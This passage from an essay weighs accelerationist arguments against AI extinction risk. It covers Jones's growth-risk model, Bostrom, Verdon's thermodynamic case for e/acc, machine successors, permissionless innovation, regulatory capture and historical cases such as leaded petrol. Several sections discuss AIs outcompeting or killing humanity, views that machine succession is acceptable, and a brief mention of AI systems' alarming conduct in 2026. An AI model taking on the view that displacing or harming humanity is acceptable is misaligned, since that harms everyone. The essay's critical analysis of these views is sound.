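where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The right-hand side is the growth that each unit of risk buys. The left-hand side measures what people stand to lose. For the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about 250,000 dollars and a year's consumption at about 40,000, so v is about 6.

If the AI adds 10 per cent to consumption each year at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. That is more than 6, so the society should use the AI until v has risen to 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5 and the society should not use it at all. Jones says he made up these risks to show how the model behaves.

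How long v takes to reach 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1 and three-quarters of it if γ is 2. With γ at 1, v rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent, so the society stops after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

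Any γ above 1 also limits how good life can get. With today's consumption set at 1 and γ at 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, so life is worth 6 units a year today and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth. A gamble on infinite wealth would risk six units to gain one, so it would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below about 14 per cent. At the discount rate Jones uses, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which lowers the threshold to 7 per cent.

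The next table uses a second version of the model and gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking. In the last column, the AI also halves the death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent a year, so people live for 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
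| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because someone who is already rich gains little from another million dollars but a lot from another century of life. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, which alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of losing it.

These results favour accelerationists less than they may seem to. Andreessen mostly promises abundance, and if γ is 2 or more, as many economists assume, abundance justifies only a small risk of extinction. The promise of longer life justifies a much larger one, but only because the model compares using the AI now with never using it. If waiting would bring the same long lives at a lower risk, a 29 per cent gamble today would be reckless. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk. Houlden (2024),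 in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model and calculated the best length of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is sometimes the best choice.

Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person faces the same danger either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would leave nobody alive.

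In Jones's model, a society that cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI brings only wealth. With less discounting and γ at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7 per cent to 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. This again assumes that they could get their longer lives in no other way.

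### Whether to count people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's papers of 2003 and 2026 give nearly opposite advice, mainly because they count different people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic said that if past generations had counted only themselves, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is one part of a more complicated moral position, and that he wanted to see what follows from it. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone alive today has a happy life.

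The critic is right about that difference, but the person-affecting view isn't just selfishness. Its defenders doubt that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people are suffering, and many of them give a great deal to strangers.

An accelerationist in the same discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which most people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked without further explanation. But most did in the same survey when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have a very good future. People's answers therefore seem to depend on what they have in mind.

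The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made an objection that holds even if future people have no moral weight. People alive now want their children to be happy and the world to go on, and a model that counts only their years of life leaves out those wishes. Bostrom replied that they also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry. That answers the point about children, but no similar wish offsets the wish for the world to go on, which Bostrom left for later work.

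Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, soon did something like this in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026). He headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although he mentioned that slowing down might make sense near the end.

Another accelerationist, writing for effective altruists, rejects *Astronomical Waste* for a different reason. Bostrom's argument concerned disasters that end all intelligent life on Earth, as a large enough asteroid might. But an AI that destroyed humanity would still exist, and could build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies. If so, the disaster would be the death of the eight billion people alive now, and it is fair to weigh their lives against the billions that faster medicine could save. The writer adds that any AI capable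 of killing everyone could also cure ageing.

The writer also distrusts predictions about the far future, and argues that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years and that nobody would accept a devastating war today for benefits in a billion years. On this view, anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future would have to show that the delay changes the outcome permanently rather than just postponing it.

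The argument allows for some delay. The writer would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both choices agree with the break-even rule, which requires a cut of 0.7 points for a one-year delay and 7.3 points for a ten-year delay. The writer disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about the facts, because the writer thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

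Critics reply that AI successors might not be conscious, in which case nobody in a galaxy full of them could enjoy it. The writer sees no reason why only biological brains should have experiences. But even conscious machines might spend their existence on things no human would recognise as worthwhile, so the claim that little would be lost needs a separate argument about their value.

The point about abilities is weaker than it looks, because what an AI can do doesn't determine what it will do. A chemist who can make a medicine can often make a poison too, so the skill alone doesn't show which one the chemist has made. Whether a powerful AI would cure people or kill them depends on its alignment, and critics want the delay so that there is time to work on alignment.

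Extinction is also an exception to the rule that nobody can predict the far future. It is hard to know what a housing law will do in 20 years, but extinction is certain to be permanent. The hope that AI will cure ageing within a few decades is itself a long-range prediction, and a doubtful one by the writer's own standards. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, cutting the risk of extinction by just 0.07 percentage points would justify a year's delay.

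## The argument from physics and evolution

Andreessen argues from the prosperity people gain and Bostrom from the years of life they gain, whereas the founders of e/acc start from physics. They claim that the universe favours civilisations that grow and use more energy, and that people should help this growth along. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) recounts that Verdon once posted that his movement was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us" (thermodynamics is the physics of heat and energy). He is half joking about the religion but serious about the physics, which was the first topic after the introductions when he debated Buterin on the a16z crypto podcast in 2026.

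Verdon makes the argument in the 2022 notes that he published as Beff Jezos, with bayeslord, and in a long interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Put together, it has five steps:

1. When a source of energy acts on matter, the matter tends to settle into arrangements that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn more of it into heat.
2. Life is one of these arrangements. Living things copy themselves, and more copies use more energy, so evolution follows from the same principle.
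3. Intelligence helps living things find energy and other resources. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
4. The future therefore probably belongs to larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
5. People should speed this process up and not try to slow it down.

The first four steps describe what tends to happen. Only the fifth is about what anyone should do.

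### The Kardashev scale

Verdon measures progress by energy use, so one of the movement's main goals is to climb the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 to classify the alien civilisations that radio astronomers might detect. The table uses Verdon's definitions and gives approximate power levels.

| Level | Power used | Watts | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|
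| Humanity today | | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Type I | all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 |
| Type II | the whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |
| Type III | the output of a whole galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ | 2 trillion trillion |

Kardashev's own Type I was much lower, at about 4 × 10¹² watts. That was roughly what humanity used in 1964, so by his definition people had already reached it.

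If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach Verdon's Type I in about 460 years and Type II in about 1,500. Reactors on the ground couldn't safely supply even Type I, because they would give off more heat than the planet now absorbs from the Sun. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, Tushnet's review of a book by Adam Becker, repeats Becker's calculation that at the present growth rate people would need every star in the observable universe within 3,700 years. But nothing travels faster than light, so by then they could have reached only the stars within 3,700 light years. Even if a civilisation expanded at the speed of light, the volume it filled would grow only with the cube of its age, so after 10,000 years that volume would be growing by about 0.03 per cent a year.

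Verdon accepts that the speed of light limits growth. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the options are "to grow or die", because the limit means the growth rate must eventually fall almost to zero. A civilisation able to survive near-zero growth could presumably survive slower growth earlier too.

### What England's theory shows

The first step relies on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who asked whether lifeless matter could become fitted to its surroundings without natural selection, a process he called dissipative adaptation. Suppose light shines on a clump of particles. Random jostling keeps changing the clump's shape, and some shapes absorb light better than others. The absorbed energy can push the clump over a barrier into a new shape, and if that energy escapes as heat, the clump can't easily go back. After many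 such changes, the clump may end up in a shape that looks designed to absorb that light.

England built on a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in 1999. If a process gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T, then

chance of the process / chance of its exact reverse = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. A process that gives off 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. It explains why a broken plate doesn't reassemble itself, but it doesn't show that plates tend to break.

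England (2015) needed three quantities to compare two outcomes: the energy of each final arrangement, how easily the matter can reach it, and how much energy the matter absorbs and gives off on the way. Giving off more heat makes an outcome more likely only if the other two quantities are about equal for both outcomes. Firewood can sit in a shed for decades, even though it would give off far more heat by burning.

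In an earlier paper, from 2013, he calculated the least heat that anything must give off to copy itself at a given speed. He estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times this minimum. But a lower limit on the heat that growth gives off doesn't imply a tendency to grow.

Tests of England's ideas have used small systems. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated random networks of 25 chemicals. Most settled into unremarkable states, but more networks than chance would predict absorbed energy unusually strongly. In 2021 England and colleagues studied small robots that flapped their arms inside a ring. The robots fell into orderly, repeating movements when the flapping knocked them about least, which is not the same as using the most energy.

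Jeremy England proposes a plausible mechanism by which some matter adapts to a source of energy, though scientists still dispute how much it explains about the origin of life. No comparable mathematics supports the founders' extension of this idea from molecules to markets, and some evidence counts against it. Britain's economy grew between 2005 and 2023 while its energy use fell by over a quarter, partly because it now imports more of its manufactured goods.

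### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if the first four steps were true, the fifth wouldn't follow. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion among effective altruists, calls this inference an example of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of thinking something is good because it is natural. A reader of the notes by Beff Jezos makes the same objection with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed other living things. The doctor's facts about nutrients might all be correct, but they wouldn't justify letting her die.

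The argument needs a premise about what is valuable, and the founders introduce one without saying so. Early in the notes, they describe matter as turning free energy into entropy, which is roughly disorder, but by the end they describe civilisation as turning free energy into "utility". Physicists can measure entropy, but utility depends on what somebody wants, and no theorem shows that producing more entropy produces more utility.

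Verdon also defends energy as a measure of progress. He thinks happiness is a bad measure because people could feel good by scrolling through TikTok forever, while energy is objective and hard to game. He is right that it is objective, but it is easy to game. In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, which burned millions of barrels a day, and few people would call that progress. An LED bulb gives as much light as an incandescent bulb for about a seventh of the power, which is a step backwards on this measure.

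He has better reasons for wanting growth. A larger civilisation could support more people, and he thinks consciousness is precious and should spread beyond the Earth. These are ordinary moral arguments, close to the ones in *Astronomical Waste*, and they don't depend on thermodynamics. But anyone who accepts them should also worry a great deal about extinction, for the reason Bostrom gave.

### Whether resistance is futile

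According to the same effective altruist contributor, supporters of e/acc often respond to the charge of fallacy by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether they believe in it or not. But obeying gravity still leaves people plenty of choices, such as whether to build a dam or fly an aeroplane, and a country could require safety tests for AI without breaking any law of physics.

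Verdon himself says that the process is "not deterministic", and that pessimism is destructive because it makes a bad future more likely. If people's beliefs can change the future, people can slow technology down, and if they can't, there is no need for a movement that urges them not to.

He also applies his doubts about prediction selectively. He declines to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone because, he says, the world is too chaotic, but he claims that physics makes the future statistically "better and grander". Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes him elsewhere as putting the risk of extinction at "zero or near zero". The chaos he cites would also prevent him from ruling disaster out.

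A weaker claim is that faster-growing societies tend to outlast slower ones. That may often be true, but selection doesn't always favour speed. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely replaced it, because their hosts lived longer and had more time to spread them. Whether competition makes it impractical to slow AI is a political question that can't be settled using thermodynamics.

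*Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (Pam, 2025), a repost of a Techdirt essay, objects to the claim of inevitability on moral grounds, arguing that e/acc puts a supposedly unavoidable technology ahead of human dignity.

### Land's machine and Andreessen's

Land also thinks that markets and machines drive their own growth, but he doesn't expect people to benefit. In his account, capitalism works in the opposite way to a thermostat, because each change causes more change instead of being corrected. Firms buy machines, the machines raise profits, and the profits pay for better machines. A firm that reinvests will outgrow one whose owners spend the money on themselves, so competition rewards growth whether or not it benefits anyone.

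Land, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, adds that thinking takes time and acceleration leaves less and less of it, so that events "increasingly just happen". He compares this to a brake failure. *Science and Culture Today* discusses an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who sees Land's philosophy as an attack on human narcissism. On this reading, everyone dies and no human value lasts, so there is no reason to think reality revolves around people. Lê believes Land's ideas differ radically from today's accelerationism.

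Land's later politics fit poorly with the idea of a process that nobody can stop. La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* explains that he attacks democracy as a brake on capitalism in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). He contrasts Western cities with Shanghai and Singapore, and warns that capitalism could sink into "demosclerosis". But if voters can stall capitalism by redistributing income, it hasn't escaped human control.

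Andreessen and Verdon think competition will keep machines useful to people. Verdon says that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, which would make unreliable systems harder to sell. Later in the interview, Fridman raised the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans domesticated wolves by favouring the ones that suited them, and he expects customers to do the same with AI by paying for systems that do what they want. He added that humans and AI are powerful together, and that it isn't clear AI alone would displace that combination.

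But wolves became dogs because humans were cleverer and controlled the food. Customers can shape AI in the same way only while they make most of the buying decisions. If AI agents ran companies and bought from one another, a system could succeed by being useful to other machines. Land and Andreessen describe much the same competition, but they disagree about whether people will still control the money.

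### Machine successors

Some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humanity. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, said in a 2023 talk that people should embrace succession by AI and prepare for it. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and accused Elon Musk of favouring his own species.

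Verdon's position is less clear. In their notes, Beff Jezos and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and argue that humans would never have existed if earlier species had feared their own offshoots. In the interview, however, Verdon says that people will most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside entirely non-biological machines, though he concedes that "we may dilute ourselves". A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* considers it a smear to say that people with such views would accept an AI that killed everyone. According to the commenter, Verdon thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That view is a reason not to want a massacre, but it would still allow conscious machines to replace people gradually.

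How the replacement happened would matter a lot. If people chose over several centuries to move into artificial bodies, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. An AI that killed eight billion people against their will would wrong all of them, however impressive its own civilisation was. The comparison with astronomy doesn't change this. Copernicus showed that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, but nobody concluded that destroying it would be acceptable. Earlier species didn't choose their successors, and Neanderthals would have had good reason to fear modern humans.

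The founders also address the worry that machine successors might not be conscious. They claim that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, because consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain level, but they give no evidence for this. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think the programs are conscious. If consciousness used energy without improving performance, competition would tend to eliminate it, and the founders would have no reason to object under their own principles.

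### The physics as a metaphor

Verdon sometimes makes more modest claims. He calls e/acc a "very thin cultural framework" and says systems work best somewhere between order and chaos. He started the movement because he thought there was too much constraint, and says he would support work on AI safety if nobody else were doing it. On this reading, the physics is a metaphor for how decentralised systems adapt, in which many people try different things and no single mistake ruins everything.

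The notes support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. But fitness in biology means success at reproducing, so the theorem also applies to things people don't want more of, such as cancer cells.

Verdon wants control of AI to be spread among many people, because a powerful few could make mistakes or be corrupted. His own comparison comes from quantum computing, his former field. Qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, are so fragile that stray heat or radiation can corrupt them. Engineers therefore spread each piece of information over many qubits, so that no single fault can destroy it.

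This version depends on whether trial and error handles new technology better than rules made in advance, which is a question about institutions. It doesn't require the universe to favour anything. The comparison with qubits also has a condition, which Verdon explains in the same interview. Extra qubits help only if each one is already reliable enough, and otherwise they add more errors than they remove. To make them that reliable, engineers must shield the machine from its surroundings and control it very tightly.

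## The argument that trial and error works better than rules set in advance

Verdon's more modest claim, that many people trying different things do better than a central authority, had a defender long before e/acc. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that inventors generally shouldn't need officials' approval before they release something new. Under his rule of permissionless innovation, a new technology is legal by default, people deal with its problems when they appear, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants a restriction, as in More's proactionary principle.

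Thierer argues that nobody can foresee how people will use a new technology, so early rules are guesses about harms that may never happen. The real harms emerge as people use the technology, and people then fix them or adapt. He argues that early rules also keep some products from being developed, a loss that is hard to see because people don't know what they missed. He also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that if people must know how an experiment will turn out before trying it, they can't try anything, and existing dangers remain.

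His main example is the internet. The American government prohibited its commercial use until 1989, and a 1982 handbook at MIT warned students not to send commercial email over its predecessor, the ARPAnet. Once the government opened the network to business, online shops, search engines and social networks followed, and nobody had to apply for a licence to start one. But mistakes on the early internet were unusually easy to correct, since the owner of a harmful website could take it down overnight.

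Thierer also cites the Food and Drug Administration's 2013 order that 23andMe stop marketing its $99 home genetic test. The agency feared that customers would act on wrong results, but in 2017 it allowed some of the health reports. The serious harm came in 2023, when hackers took ancestry and family data on 6.9 million customers. This supports Thierer's claim that regulators often worry about the wrong danger. It also shows a limit to fixing problems afterwards, because people can't replace stolen family data the way they can replace a stolen password.

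### How much evidence a restriction needs

Thierer describes the precautionary principle as a demand that inventors prove their technology will do no harm at all. Nobody could meet that standard, and the Rio Declaration doesn't require it. In a passage from his 2020 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Thierer says innovators should count as "innocent until proven guilty" but accepts restrictions where there is a compelling reason for them. So he and a moderate defender of precaution disagree mostly about how much evidence should be needed to justify a restriction.

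A simple calculation shows what that should depend on. Suppose a technology is worth B if it turns out to be safe and costs H if it turns out to be harmful, and p is the chance that it is harmful. A ban does less damage on average than permission when p × H is larger than (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > B / (B + H)

If the harm would be as large as the benefit, a ban is justified only when the chance of harm is better than even. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. The amount of evidence that counts as "compelling" must therefore differ between a dating app and an engineered virus. The size of the harm also depends on how quickly people can notice and stop it. When a company can withdraw a product within a week, the harm is small and a trial is usually the cheapest way to find out whether the product is harmful.

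Thierer says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* that governments following a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safe only through failures. Aviation did become safe partly through failures, but investigators had to examine the crashes, and governments now certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers. In *The Precautionary Empire*, Collin McCune (2025), who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, also uses early aviation as a warning against regulation. But he describes a confusing patchwork of state and federal rules, and complains that coherent federal oversight came too late.

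McCune also wants start-ups to experiment as companies do in medical trials. These trials are a form of trial and error, but a drug company needs permission to begin one. It first tests the drug on a few volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and gives it to more people only if the results are good enough.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen thinks that rules also tend to help the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he uses an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they believed that drink ruined lives. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same bans because they no longer had legal competitors.

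In Andreessen's account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Economists call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant for it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that he too opposed capture, but he also recommended licensing AI above a certain level of capability (Fortune, 2023).

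Andreessen's historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another banking crisis. He points out that the banks that were too big to fail in 2008 are now much larger, and McCune adds that over a thousand small banks have closed since. But small banks were disappearing long before the act. The number of American commercial banks fell by about 300 a year between 1984 and 2010, and by about 190 a year from then until 2023. Almost no new banks formed after 2010, but two economists at the Federal Reserve, Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks without any new rules.

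Europe's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, is better evidence for him. Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent soon after the law took effect. The market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google gained share. So a general rule can unintentionally entrench large firms.

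A legislature can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. McCune complains that a five-person business shouldn't have to meet standards designed for a trillion-dollar company. California's AI safety law of 2025 mostly meets this objection, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above 500 million dollars. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. Its text contained no ban on open-source AI, contrary to McCune's claim, but opponents feared that its liability rules would have much the same effect. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which suggests that they didn't expect it to protect them from competition.

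Political spending also fits Andreessen's theory poorly. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen helped start, said it had raised 125 million dollars in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting 65 million dollars into state elections to support politicians friendly to AI. On the other side, Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Direct lobbying is cheaper, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about 3 million dollars on it in Washington in 2025. These totals leave out grants from philanthropic foundations, which McCune blames for much of the pressure to regulate. Still, most of the industry's election money has come from companies and investors who want fewer rules, and an industry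 can also capture policy by preventing a rule.

Anthropic fits the theory better, because it is a large company that asks for regulation. Sacks accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture the regulators. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. The two companies may want protection from smaller rivals, or they may have been alarmed by what their own systems had done that summer. Andreessen himself writes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

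### Nuclear power

Andreessen's favourite example of harmful precaution is resistance to nuclear power. His manifesto gives no figures for its cost, but economists have estimated the cost of two shutdowns.

After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once, and closed the last three in 2023. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used machine learning and hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to predict which German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and compared this with what happened. They found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 version of the study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the closures cost 12 billion dollars a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to 3 to 8 billion euros, still mostly from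 deaths. By comparison, the World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation.

Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) used differences between regions to estimate that people used less electricity as prices rose, and that about 1,280 more people died in very cold weather as a result between 2011 and 2014, in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. He and Tanaka (2023) found that the government's campaigns to save electricity also raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, and officials link more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation, which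 was also a precaution.

These numbers depend on statistical models, but they are strong evidence that restricting a technology can kill people. They are weaker evidence for permissionless innovation. By 2011 governments had decades of data on reactors, so Germany wasn't waiting to learn whether nuclear power was safe. It gave too little weight to the known dangers of coal. Companies have also always needed a licence to build a commercial reactor, so the industry achieved its good safety record under heavy regulation.

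Advocates can answer that the regulation went too far and made reactors too expensive to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American construction costs and found that safety rules were only part of the reason costs rose. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers.

### Leaded petrol

Chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the company began selling it in petrol in 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and the following year the US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before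 the public noticed.

The companies answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban, but recommended more research. For the next 40 years, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

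McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined blood tests with records of petrol use. They estimated that about 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as children, and that the population had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. The racing organisation NASCAR was exempt from the ban and kept using leaded fuel until 2007. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021) compared places near racetracks with other places, before and after NASCAR switched to unleaded fuel, and found that the lead had raised deaths among elderly people.

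Trial and error failed here because drivers noticed the benefit immediately but couldn't see the harm. Thierer prefers to deal with harms through the courts, but a child who had lost three IQ points couldn't know it, let alone prove which company was responsible. Lawsuits can also slow innovation. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that patenting of medical implants fell by about a third after a wave of American lawsuits over faulty jaw implants frightened the suppliers of plastics for other implants.

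Thierer could say that lead was a known poison, so his exception for compelling cases would have allowed a ban in 1925. Perhaps it would, but the officials who heard the evidence that year weren't convinced.

### Errors that people can't undo

David Collingridge of Aston University generalised the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which carmakers had designed their engines to use.

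Thierer makes the first half of the Collingridge dilemma his own argument, and his critics rely on the second half. Like Thierer, Collingridge didn't trust forecasts. He advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct, which usually come in small units and are quick to build. Solar panels meet that standard much better than nuclear reactors, which each take years to build and run for decades. Quiggin (2023), an Australian economist who replied to Andreessen's manifesto, calls solar panels the best evidence for techno-optimism. The world was then adding about 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as the capacity of all existing nuclear plants, while new reactors barely kept pace with closures.

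In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that almost certainly destroys the civilisation that discovers it, unless governments can reliably stop every individual or country that wants to use it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to build, but nobody knew they would be until physicists had worked it out. A good record so far doesn't prove that the urn has no black balls, because a civilisation that drew one would not survive to record it.

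Trial and error would not work for such a technology, because there would be no second try after the first error. But Bostrom's remedies are frightening. He says that if people can't stop inventing, the world might need global government and surveillance of nearly everyone, and he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones. He doesn't recommend building it, and he admits that it could produce a permanent tyranny. Accelerationists can reply that a danger nobody can describe would justify any restriction. Andreessen makes a similar complaint about AI risk in his 2023 essay, asking what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close.

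### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new one is dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at an unknown date and damages every sector that uses the technology. Only some sectors can then go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

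Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous and that, if it is, it has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 20 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is therefore to let a few sectors adopt the technology first, then add the others, slowly to begin with and faster later.

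Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power, as it would if criminals misused a very capable AI. In an invented example, a sector gains 2 units by adopting a technology a year early. There is a 5 per cent chance of disaster and, if disaster strikes, a 50 per cent chance that the sector is stuck with the technology and loses 60 units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 units, so early adoption is worthwhile. If faster progress doubles the eventual loss to 120 units, the expected loss rises to 3 units and it is better to wait. Waiting loses only one year's gain, because the sector can still adopt the technology later.

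Firms left alone would adopt the technology too fast, because some of the damage falls on others. A social media company might profit from AI disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A single tax on every use of the technology would help but wouldn't be enough, because the danger differs between sectors. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the best outcome might come from combining a tax with restrictions on particular sectors. McCune also wants rules on how people use AI instead of on its development, so he and Acemoglu partly agree about what to regulate. But McCune would put the burden of proof on the regulator, while in the model, sectors have to wait for evidence of safety.

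The case for waiting weakens or disappears if some of the assumptions change. If every sector could go back, the expected loss in the example would be much smaller. The case also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. According to The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists believe that people learn only by doing. If they are right, nobody learns anything by waiting, and it would be better to start earlier. But even then, a small trial might reveal the danger as well as a large one, and fewer people would be stuck if it went wrong.

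### The AI incidents of 2026

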